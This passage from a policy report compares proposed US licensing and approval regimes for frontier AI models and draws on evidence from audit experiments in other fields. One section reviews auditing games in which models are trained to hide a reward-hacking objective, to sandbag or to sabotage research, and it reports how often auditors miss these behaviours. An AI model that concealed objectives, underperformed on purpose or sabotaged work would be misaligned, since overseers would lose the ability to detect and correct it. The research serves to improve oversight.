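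*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that misuse is hard to prevent once people have access, and that copies can spread quickly. It therefore called for safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were building. One option for enforcement was for governments to require a licence to deploy a frontier model or, more intrusively, to develop one.

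Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for decades, was more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell examined approval regulation, in which a government licenses a product only after the maker has run a required minimum of experiments. They thought copying drug approval directly would suit frontier AI poorly. A drug is a fixed substance, but it is hard to define where one AI product ends and the next begins. Regulators can't put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, which can also spread far beyond the user. Responsibility is divided among the companies that train, adapt and deploy a model.

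Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of approval but suggested that governments first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. Policy roughly followed that course for a while. CSIS describes an emerging consensus on having companies write and publish safety frameworks, which became the core of the state laws. Some lawmakers still pursued licensing, though. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have required developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

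### Who supports approval now

The incidents of summer 2026 revived stricter proposals. On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition called for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, but it did not ask for a licensing requirement.

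In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) goes further and argues that a model that fails an independent review should not be released to the public. He objects to voluntary review mainly because a company can withdraw from it. He also objects to the way officials blocked Fable 5 after a private warning. He considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable and doubts that a warning about a flaw in that model would have led to the same order. He thinks the government can already veto releases, so a legal procedure would mainly make the veto more predictable.

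For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey in April and May 2023, and 51 responded. Of the respondents, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should commission third-party audits of powerful models before deploying them. On average, respondents also agreed that companies should notify a government body before deployment, but less strongly.

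Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to judge 27 safety measures. Third-party audits before deployment were among the three that stood out, with more than 60% agreement in each of four risk areas. This survey is somewhat more informative because the experts judged whether measures would work and were technically feasible, and they included specialists in fields such as critical infrastructure and weapons.

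These results make it hard to dismiss outside audits as a fringe demand, particularly since the 2023 respondents included company staff, but they are much weaker evidence for mandatory approval. An expert can want an auditor to examine every model and still oppose giving any outsider a veto, and none of the 50 statements in the 2023 survey included a proposal for a licence. The researchers also chose whom to invite, and 41 of the 92 people invited didn't answer. Above all, respondents were predicting how well audits would work when few audits of frontier models had taken place, so their agreement doesn't show how often audits catch problems.

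### Four bills compared

By December 2026, Congress had three proposals that would give the government power to block dangerous frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of model evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's office announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would set up a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and said the law should require them everywhere.

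The FRONTIER Act is older and less strict. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a longer draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent verification organisations, private auditors that check a developer's safety claims. The MONITOR Act would also use them.

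The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with current support from both parties. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and models would have to meet government standards.

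The fourth bill came from Anthropic, which had been circulating a confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

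| Bill | Who tests the model | What stops a release | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The absence of approval | The developer waits |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | A government order | The developer can proceed unless officials act |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet a standard, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary has to decide whether to block |
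| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | A court's decision | The developer can proceed unless a court agrees to block |

The answers in the last column follow from who has to act first under each bill, but a specific rule on missed deadlines could change any of them.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the clearest trigger. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California's law, and counts the computing used in later substantial modifications. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training such a model. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines catastrophic risk to include harm from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it. Harm from a model that escapes during a test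 could therefore count even if the company never meant to release the model.

But the July bill did not require anyone to decide, before release, whether a model was safe enough. Sexton explains that a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. If the verifier found nothing that serious, or hadn't finished looking, no decision was required. In the report's terms, this is external assessment combined with an emergency brake.

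In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a similar combination of a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws, which the three later proposals avoid doing.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose government testers think there is a one-in-ten chance that a new model could help an amateur cause an epidemic, and the developer thinks the chance is negligible. More testing might settle the question, but it would take two months.

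Under a licensing system such as the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval and ask for the two months of tests, and the developer would have to wait for the results. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and a one-in-ten estimate might well not be enough. The developer could release the model before the uncertainty was resolved, exposing the public to the risk.

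The SAFE AI Act falls somewhere between these. Hashim and colleagues describe a power to block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. That standard would probably cover a one-in-ten chance of an epidemic. Jacobs describes a separate emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This higher bar is sensible for an order that officials can issue before the normal review finishes.

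A demanding standard of proof protects developers from arbitrary decisions, and the Fable 5 episode helps explain why Anthropic would want a judge involved. In the decision rule from the theory section, requiring proof of imminent catastrophe lowers f, the chance of wrongly holding a safe project. But it also lowers c, because reviewers may correctly suspect a hazard and still be unable to stop it.

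A bill could avoid much of this problem by setting a higher standard for longer holds. Officials might need only reasonable suspicion to hold a model for 30 days while they finish testing it, stronger evidence to extend the hold, and a court's agreement to block the model indefinitely. Suspicion alone could then delay a developer by at most 30 days.

### Too few qualified reviewers

Most American proposals depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and considers this too little for systematic assessment. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), called it "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and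 had stopped publishing its research.

A rough calculation indicates the size of the shortage. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $15 million pays for 50 people. If half of them review models and a proper review takes two person-years, such as 12 people working for two months, CAISI could complete about 12 reviews a year. It would need to complete 30 if five developers each had three major models a year, and each model were reviewed before internal deployment and again before release.

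Congress could increase CAISI's budget. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the longer draft behind the FRONTIER Act, would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. In late June, the House science committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Sexton notes that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, also favours at least $100 million, so support extends well beyond campaigners for regulation.

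On the same assumptions, $100 million would pay for about 330 people and more than 80 reviews a year. Recruiting the staff may be harder than securing the money, because CAISI would have to hire about as many people as the whole field of independent reviewers now employs, or train new ones. If it recruited mainly from the existing organisations, the total number of reviewers would barely change.

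The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would also require many staff. Placing ten evaluators in each of five companies would use all 50 people that the current budget might support. Embedded evaluators could work faster than outsiders who have to request every document, but they would need colleagues elsewhere to set standards and check their judgement.

Supporters of approval can reply that the strict tier is small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's policy framework of the same name, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that having the government run assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. This reply is good if only a few major models a year need approval, but much weaker if every important update needs a review. A bill's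 definition of "substantial modification" could therefore affect the workload more than its definition of a frontier model.

### What happens when the deadline passes

Developers want reviewers to have a deadline. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined sets one, and it lets a developer release its model if CAISI hasn't finished by then. The institute concludes that the review requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI also can't block deployment under this framework, so a developer could release its model even if the review produced alarming results.

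If a share g of reviews finish before the deadline, a default release changes the earlier formula for the hazards that get through from N(1 − sc) to N(1 − scg), even if the reviewers can block a model. Here s is the share of missed hazards that reach the outside reviewers, and c is the share of those that they catch. If the reviewers finish 12 of the 30 reviews, g is 0.4. With s at 0.75 and c at 0.5, the eight hazards in the earlier example fall to 6.8, the same number as when project teams decide which of their own projects to refer. If every review finished on time, they would fall to five.

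Even this is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that hazardous models are as likely as others to get a finished review. Models with unfamiliar abilities take longer to test, so reviewers may finish the easy cases and run out of time on the ones that matter most. A developer could also exploit the time limit by submitting several models together or answering questions slowly.

The alternative is to hold each model until its review is complete. No unreviewed model gets through, but the queue grows by 18 a year. After two years, 36 reviews would be waiting, which is three years' work. Politicians would then face pressure to find more money, narrow the trigger or tell the reviewers to hurry. Hurried reviews can look like progress because g rises to 1 while c falls unnoticed.

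The default when a review is unfinished can vary by model. A hold makes more sense for a model that may have crossed a top capability threshold, because an unfinished review is a poor reason to assume safety. A modest update to an approved model could go ahead if reviewers have not responded within 30 days. The 30-day count should pause while a developer owes the reviewers information, and the regulator should publish how many models were approved by default. Without that figure, the process could appear to work even if most approvals were automatic.

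### Delay

Frontier companies release models every few months, and Sexton acknowledges that agencies such as the FDA can take years to act. A slow review holds back useful models along with dangerous ones and can leave defenders without a tool for finding security flaws before attackers do. The June controls on Anthropic's models caused some harm of this kind.

Much of the delay is avoidable if reviewers start early. A two-month review that began with internal use would have fitted easily into GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI, though perhaps not into Mythos Preview's shorter period inside Anthropic. Requiring approval before internal deployment is harder to accommodate, because the developer can't use the finished model while reviewers test it. Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait by testing versions of the model saved during training.

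Sexton's proposal would limit the drawbacks of mandatory approval in two other ways. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model first and could begin using it while officials considered a wider release. Decisions to block or release a model would also be time-limited and reversible as far as possible. Officials can easily lift a hold, but they can't undo a release once people have downloaded the model's weights. The case for waiting for a full review is therefore stronger for a model with public weights than for one the developer can switch off.

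The SAFE AI Act has a different timing problem. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, regular reviews would begin around July 2028. CAISI could use the time to hire people and write standards. It would also be wise to run a few voluntary or temporary reviews, since the staff would otherwise have no practice before the first mandatory ones.

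### Capture by companies or politicians

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. Capture is a worry with private verifiers because, as Sexton notes, the AI companies would pay them and they could become rubber stamps. A verifier that fails an important client's model may lose the client.

Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the policy group Fathom, supports the verifiers in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could encourage better testing methods, but much depends on who chooses the verifier. If each verifier would pass 40% of hazardous models, their judgements are independent, and a developer can try three, the chance that at least one passes a hazardous model is 78%, and it rises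 as competition gives the developer more verifiers to try.

Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes doesn't solve the problem either when the worst outcomes are rare, because a careless verifier could work for years without a catastrophe and look no different from a careful one. A regulator could instead assign verifiers to companies, collect the fees itself, and submit models with known flaws to see which verifiers find them. This would keep most of the benefit of having several organisations with different methods.

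Government reviewers face less commercial pressure but more political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the Associated Press story, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Sexton warns that any administration could use control over releases for purposes other than safety, and he hopes private verifiers might insulate the decision. But under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would still have made the final decision.

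All three current proposals put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which blocked and then restored Anthropic's models. Moving the tests to different people therefore does not by itself answer the political objection. Published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal would help, because outsiders could then see whether officials had treated two similar models differently. They cannot make that comparison under the federal framework because it is secret. An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms would offer more protection, but it would take longer to set up and might find it harder to get classified information.

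### Large companies and their rivals

Licensing can protect established companies by making it expensive for others to compete. OpenAI's early support for licences gave critics an easy reason to suspect this. A company with hundreds of lawyers can handle a long application much more easily than one with 30 employees, and it may also help write the technical standards that its smaller rival has to meet.

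The usual reply is to exempt small companies. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), the main duties in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would apply only to frontier developers with gross revenue above $500 million. A $200,000 review, the figure used in the earlier example, would be 0.04% of that revenue. Waiting would cost more, but a two-month hold is unlikely to bankrupt a company of that size.

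A revenue threshold could exempt dangerous models, however, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. A new company could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations while having almost no revenue. Exempting it would protect competition but undermine the law's purpose. It would be better to apply the same safety test to every model above the danger threshold and help smaller developers with the fees and paperwork.

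Trade secrets are a related concern. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the auditing rules and data-sharing requirements in Obernolte and Trahan's bill could put entrepreneurs' secrets at risk. This is a fair objection to sending model weights and training methods to several private firms. It applies less to testing on the developer's own secure premises, as in OpenAI's embedded pilot, where reviewers can examine a model without taking a copy. Reviewers could still remember secrets, which is a particular risk if they later work for a competitor, so restrictions on their next job may be necessary.

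### Thresholds that go out of date

The 2023 Senate framework used GPT-4 as its example of a sophisticated model. A rule built around that example would now cover many ordinary models and flood any approving body with applications. A fixed computing threshold can also end up too high, as better methods let developers get dangerous abilities from less computing. Counting later modifications, as the July FRONTIER Act does, closes one loophole but leaves out the computing a model uses when it runs.

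Congress could let the regulator change the threshold without a new law. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act is designed to adapt as the technology changes. This flexibility makes the rules more durable, but it also lets companies and politicians press the regulator to raise a threshold quietly, which can remove a model from review. The safeguard suggested earlier for companies' own rules would work here too. The regulator could lower a threshold at once but would have to give public notice and wait before raising one.

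According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the inputs to developing them. For example, a developer might have to stop for review after every fourfold increase in computing, whatever level it started from. Such a rule would not need a new threshold each time models improved. A limit on capabilities would be harder to apply, because a benchmark that the latest models have nearly mastered can't measure how much better the next one is.

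## What controlled experiments show about auditors and second checks

The bills before Congress differ on who should test AI models and who should choose the testers. Researchers have studied similar questions in other fields by assigning auditors at random and then independently measuring what the auditors should have found. The most informative of these experiments took place at factories in western India.

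### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

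Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they picked each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

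Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare two readings of the same pollutants at the same plants. Their estimates imply roughly these figures:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
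| Violations the auditors reported for every 100 the engineers found | 35 | 86 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the new system itself and not just from better firms signing up.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for the worst violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had lost their electricity or water at least once as a penalty. The auditors couldn't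 close plants, so in this report's terms they provided external assessment, backed by a regulator with the power to enforce.

The main limitation is that the researchers changed four things together: assignment, the source and level of pay, re-checking, and bonuses for accuracy. They had too few plants to test each change separately. Some of the changes might also do little alone. For example, a randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to invent readings if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking them. The bonuses may have mattered, because reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped just as they began. But no randomly chosen group received the bonuses without the other changes, so the jump could have another cause.

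The Gujarat experiment is the closest test of the earlier suggestion that a regulator should assign AI verifiers, collect their fees and check their work. Under the usual arrangement, in which the company picks and pays the auditor, auditors reported about a third as many violations as the engineers found, far below the 90% reporting rate that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed. Part of the shortfall may come from readings the auditors never took.

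An AI regulator would find it much harder to copy the re-checks. An engineer can measure a boiler's smoke again and expect an answer most people will accept. If two auditors disagree about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a third test may not show which of them is right. Planting models with known flaws partly solves this, but only for the kinds of flaws the regulator knows how to create.

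### Raising the chance of an audit

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken varied the likelihood of an audit while keeping the auditors the same. He studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with government money. Before construction began, officials in 283 randomly selected villages learned that government auditors would definitely examine their project. The other 325 villages faced the usual audit probability of about 4%.

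Olken needed a measure of theft that didn't depend on the auditors. After the villages finished their roads, engineers dug ten small holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate of the road's cost with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost in honest construction.

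About 28% of spending on the roads was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, and about 19% in villages that expected one. Olken put the overall effect at about eight percentage points. One of his calculations for the roads alone gave a smaller effect that could have been due to chance, but the evidence was stronger when he included related works such as culverts. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so the improvement came mainly from the prospect of an audit. For AI, this favours telling developers before training that a review will happen, instead of deciding on one when the model is finished.

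Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which rarely proved theft. Prosecutions were also rare. The audits seemed to work best where the village head faced an election within two years and had more to lose from a bad report read out at a public meeting.

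Officials also gave more of the construction jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit. The auditors didn't check who got the jobs, so this may have been another way to profit from the project. AI developers could respond similarly without being dishonest. If outside reviewers test only for hacking and weapons, a company has a reason to move its safety staff to those areas and spend less time on other dangers.

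The same experiment tested a second kind of check. In some villages, Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but the average reduction in missing money was small and could have been due to chance.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) studied these villages again in a working paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, looking separately at villages that were certain to be audited and those that were not. They found that involving villagers substantially reduced missing money where no audit was planned, but that the effect disappeared where one was. They argue that people put less effort into monitoring when they expect the government to do it.

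The officials under review took more care when they expected an audit, but the other people checking on them may have taken less. This makes Sagan's worry about extra guards more specific. Outside approval might make an AI project team more careful but the company's own safety reviewers less careful. The Indonesian evidence for the second effect is weaker, since it comes from a later reanalysis and concerns volunteers, who can stay home more easily than a safety reviewer with a salary and a manager.

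### A second nurse

Hospitals have much more experience with routine second checks. Two nurses often have to verify the patient, drug and dose before giving certain high-risk drugs. This check is cheap compared with an AI audit, and hospitals do it so often that one might expect its benefits to be well established.

*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* recounts a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. Double-checking reduced errors by 29%, but this prevented only about one error for every 1,160 medications checked, and the researchers doubted that the reduction mattered clinically.

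A later review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* makes the stronger claim that the review showed double-checking is "not an effective intervention". Most of the reviewed studies didn't define an independent check or record whether nurses carried one out, so they can't show whether a proper second check works.

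The intensive-care paper's own result links double-checking to a 30% lower risk of missed doses. This evidence is observational. Second checks were not assigned to prescriptions at random, so the nurses who did them may have been more careful generally, or less busy.

Second checks vary greatly in how independent they are. Suppose a patient needs 50 milligrams of a drug and the bottle contains 10 milligrams per millilitre. In an independent check, the second nurse works out that the dose is 5 millilitres before seeing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse holds up a syringe and says "6 millilitres", and the second confirms that it holds 6 without calculating the dose. Both nurses sign the form either way. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten these checks, points out that a completed form doesn't show that the second nurse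 checked independently. Common obstacles are interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check isn't necessary.

*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation of giving a patient an opioid. The typical participant completed only one of the seven items in the double-check, and fewer than half checked the dose. The exercise had no single-check group, so it measures how well people follow the procedure, not how many errors a second person prevents.

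An outside assessor who reads a developer's safety case before testing the model is in much the same position as the second nurse looking at the syringe. The developer's explanation may draw the assessor's attention towards risks the developer has already considered. It would be better for assessors to write down their own list of dangers and run some tests before reading the developer's conclusions, to reduce the correlated errors described earlier. The nursing studies support the distinction between independent checks and checks made after seeing someone else's answer, but they don't measure how many more errors an independent check would catch.

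### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Gujarat's auditors could have measured the pollution if they had wanted to, but an AI auditor may look hard for a hazard and still miss it. Researchers study this with blind auditing games, in which they train a model to have a particular problem and ask people who haven't been told what it is to find it.

In the best-known auditing game, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model. Three of them found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the fourth team could only send the model questions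 and read its answers, while a team that succeeded also had the model's weights and training data.

This is good evidence that deeper access can help, but it comes from one model and only one team with restricted access, which might have been less skilled or less lucky. The game also leaves unclear whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful team that Goyal and colleagues describe had both.

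People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The key tools were for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data. But Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

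Pooling helped less than one might expect. Four fully independent agents, each with a 13% chance of finding the objective, would find it at least once 43% of the time, and Anthropic's larger group did no better. The agents tended to fix on an early idea, and a person or a system must also recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the test model from a publicly available one. The rebuilt model had habits such as adding needless decimal places and recommending films for no good reason. Simple questioning techniques revealed the objective at first but failed once the researchers trained the model to conceal it, which is consistent with the first game. But the researchers didn't ask human teams to investigate the rebuilt model, so the study doesn't replicate the comparison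 between levels of access.

### When more access helps

*AuditBench* tests access on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could make ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool generated many varied prompts for the model to continue and showed the agent the results, which raised the success rate to 58% without using the model's internals.

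Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped the auditing agent on some of the easier models but made it slightly worse on harder ones. Even when a tool found a useful clue, the agent often ignored or misread it. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee a better audit if the auditor lacks the skill or time to use it. The researchers planted all these behaviours in versions of one base model, and the auditor was a fairly small AI model. A team of experienced people might get more out of the same tools.

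The amount of access an auditor needs also depends on what is being tested. Goyal and colleagues trained simple neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, the number of questions they could ask and their computing power. More questions and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups of people differently. Access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer during an audit. A little internal access helped considerably in detecting a language model's lies, but further access brought only small gains and sometimes made the auditor worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies. This suggests that a regulator should ask for the access each test needs, because a single standard package could expose trade secrets unnecessarily in one test and still be inadequate for another.

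Two smaller games tested whole audits. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models were hiding some of their ability. The team classified only one correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless models. When it was also allowed to train the models, it found one it had missed and got two right, but random guessing would have done about as well. One team and five models are too few to estimate a catch rate, but the false accusations suggest that an overly cautious outside approver could hold up many safe projects.

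The auditor in Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) did much better. Working with an AI tool, an Anthropic researcher correctly distinguished three sabotaging models from two harmless ones within two hours. The tool alone clearly identified only one of the three. It had recorded plain evidence against the other two, but its summary did not convey it clearly. An approving body that read only the summary could have approved both. The task was also easier because the models made no effort to hide what they were doing.

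None of these games directly tests whether an outside team catches what an internal team missed. The closest evidence is in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). Auditors in that study did little better than chance at spotting sabotaged research, and combining the best findings of two audits raised the average identification score from 21.9% to 33.9%. On that measure, a second auditor catches about 15% of what the first misses, if somebody can tell which findings are right. The 50% in the running example therefore looks optimistic for hazards this well hidden.

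### Paying for honesty and paying for skill

The catch rate c depends on both finding a hazard and reporting it. Changing who appoints and pays reviewers, as in Gujarat, mainly affects whether they report the hazards they find, while the access and skill tested in the AI games mainly affect whether they find them.

Suppose outside AI reviewers can find half of the hazards that internal review missed. If they reported these at the rate of Gujarat's ordinary auditors, c would be about 0.18, compared with 0.43 at the rate under the new system. In the running example with an independent trigger, the number of hazards getting through would fall from about 7 to 5.4. If the reviewers could find only 15% of the missed hazards, 7.2 would get through even at the better reporting rate. This calculation borrows a reporting rate from a very different industry, and the Gujarat figures don't cleanly separate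 dishonesty from skipped measurements. But it shows why outside review could add too little to be worthwhile if the auditor is independent but has too little access, or is well equipped but chosen by the developer.

The evidence for changing how auditors are appointed and paid is stronger than the evidence on what access they need, because it comes from hundreds of randomly assigned industrial plants and includes a measured fall in pollution. The evidence on access comes from tests with deliberately inserted problems and, in the games with human auditors, a handful of teams. It would be reasonable to apply the Gujarat reforms to AI auditors now and to treat any list of required access as provisional.

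### Tiered review against uniform review

None of the experiments described here compares tiered review with uniform review. Gujarat has tiers. The most polluting plants must use an engineering college or similar institution as their auditor, while the next group uses private firms. But the researchers studied only the second group and changed the rules within it. Olken compared strict auditing with light auditing, but he assigned villages to each at random, so his results show what stricter review does for an average project and not whether officials could have identified the villages that most needed an audit.

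One hospital survey does compare the two approaches, though only observationally. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, 89 Italian units for newborn babies reported which drugs a second person checked during preparation and how often errors occurred:

| Which drugs get a second check | Units | Units reporting at least five errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Only high-alert drugs | 35 | 24 (69%) |
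| None | 24 | 9 (38%) |

This survey links tiered checking to more frequent reported errors, but a survey of this kind can't show why. Units that checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that checked everything. However, units with no second check reported far fewer errors than the tiered units, which makes it hard to believe that tiering caused the difference. Units with many errors may have introduced checks for their most dangerous drugs in response. Some units may also have been better at noticing and recording their mistakes.

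AI researchers could run a proper comparison fairly cheaply, because AI auditors can repeat an auditing game without remembering the answer. They could take 100 models and plant dangers in ten. An internal team should review all 100 first. Two groups of auditors would then get 500 hours each. One group would spend five hours on every model. The other would screen each model for half an hour, then spend 18 hours on each of the 25 that looked most suspicious. The researchers could then count how many of the dangers missed by the internal team reached the long review, and how many each group found.

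## What outcome records show: medical devices and ethics boards

No regulator has run that comparison, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted medical devices into tiers since the 1970s, and its public databases list the ones that manufacturers later recalled. University ethics boards, a Stanford panel for AI research and Microsoft's internal reviewers have left smaller records. Nobody assigned these devices and projects to tiers at random, so the results are harder to interpret than those from Gujarat's factories.

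### Three routes to the American device market

The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk, and each class normally takes its own route to market. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, describe the routes as follows:

| Class | Example | Usual route | What the manufacturer must show before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, minimal risk | Tongue depressor | Exempt from review | Usually nothing |
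| II, moderate risk | Powered wheelchair | 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale |
| III, high risk | Implantable pacemaker | Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |

Premarket approval requires a clinical trial, while manufacturers often get 510(k) clearance with laboratory tests and a description of the device. Both routes require outside approval, because the manufacturer can't sell the device until the FDA agrees. Only devices exempt from both resemble AI projects that go ahead on internal documentation. The FDA's records are therefore mostly useful for comparing a light outside review with a thorough one.

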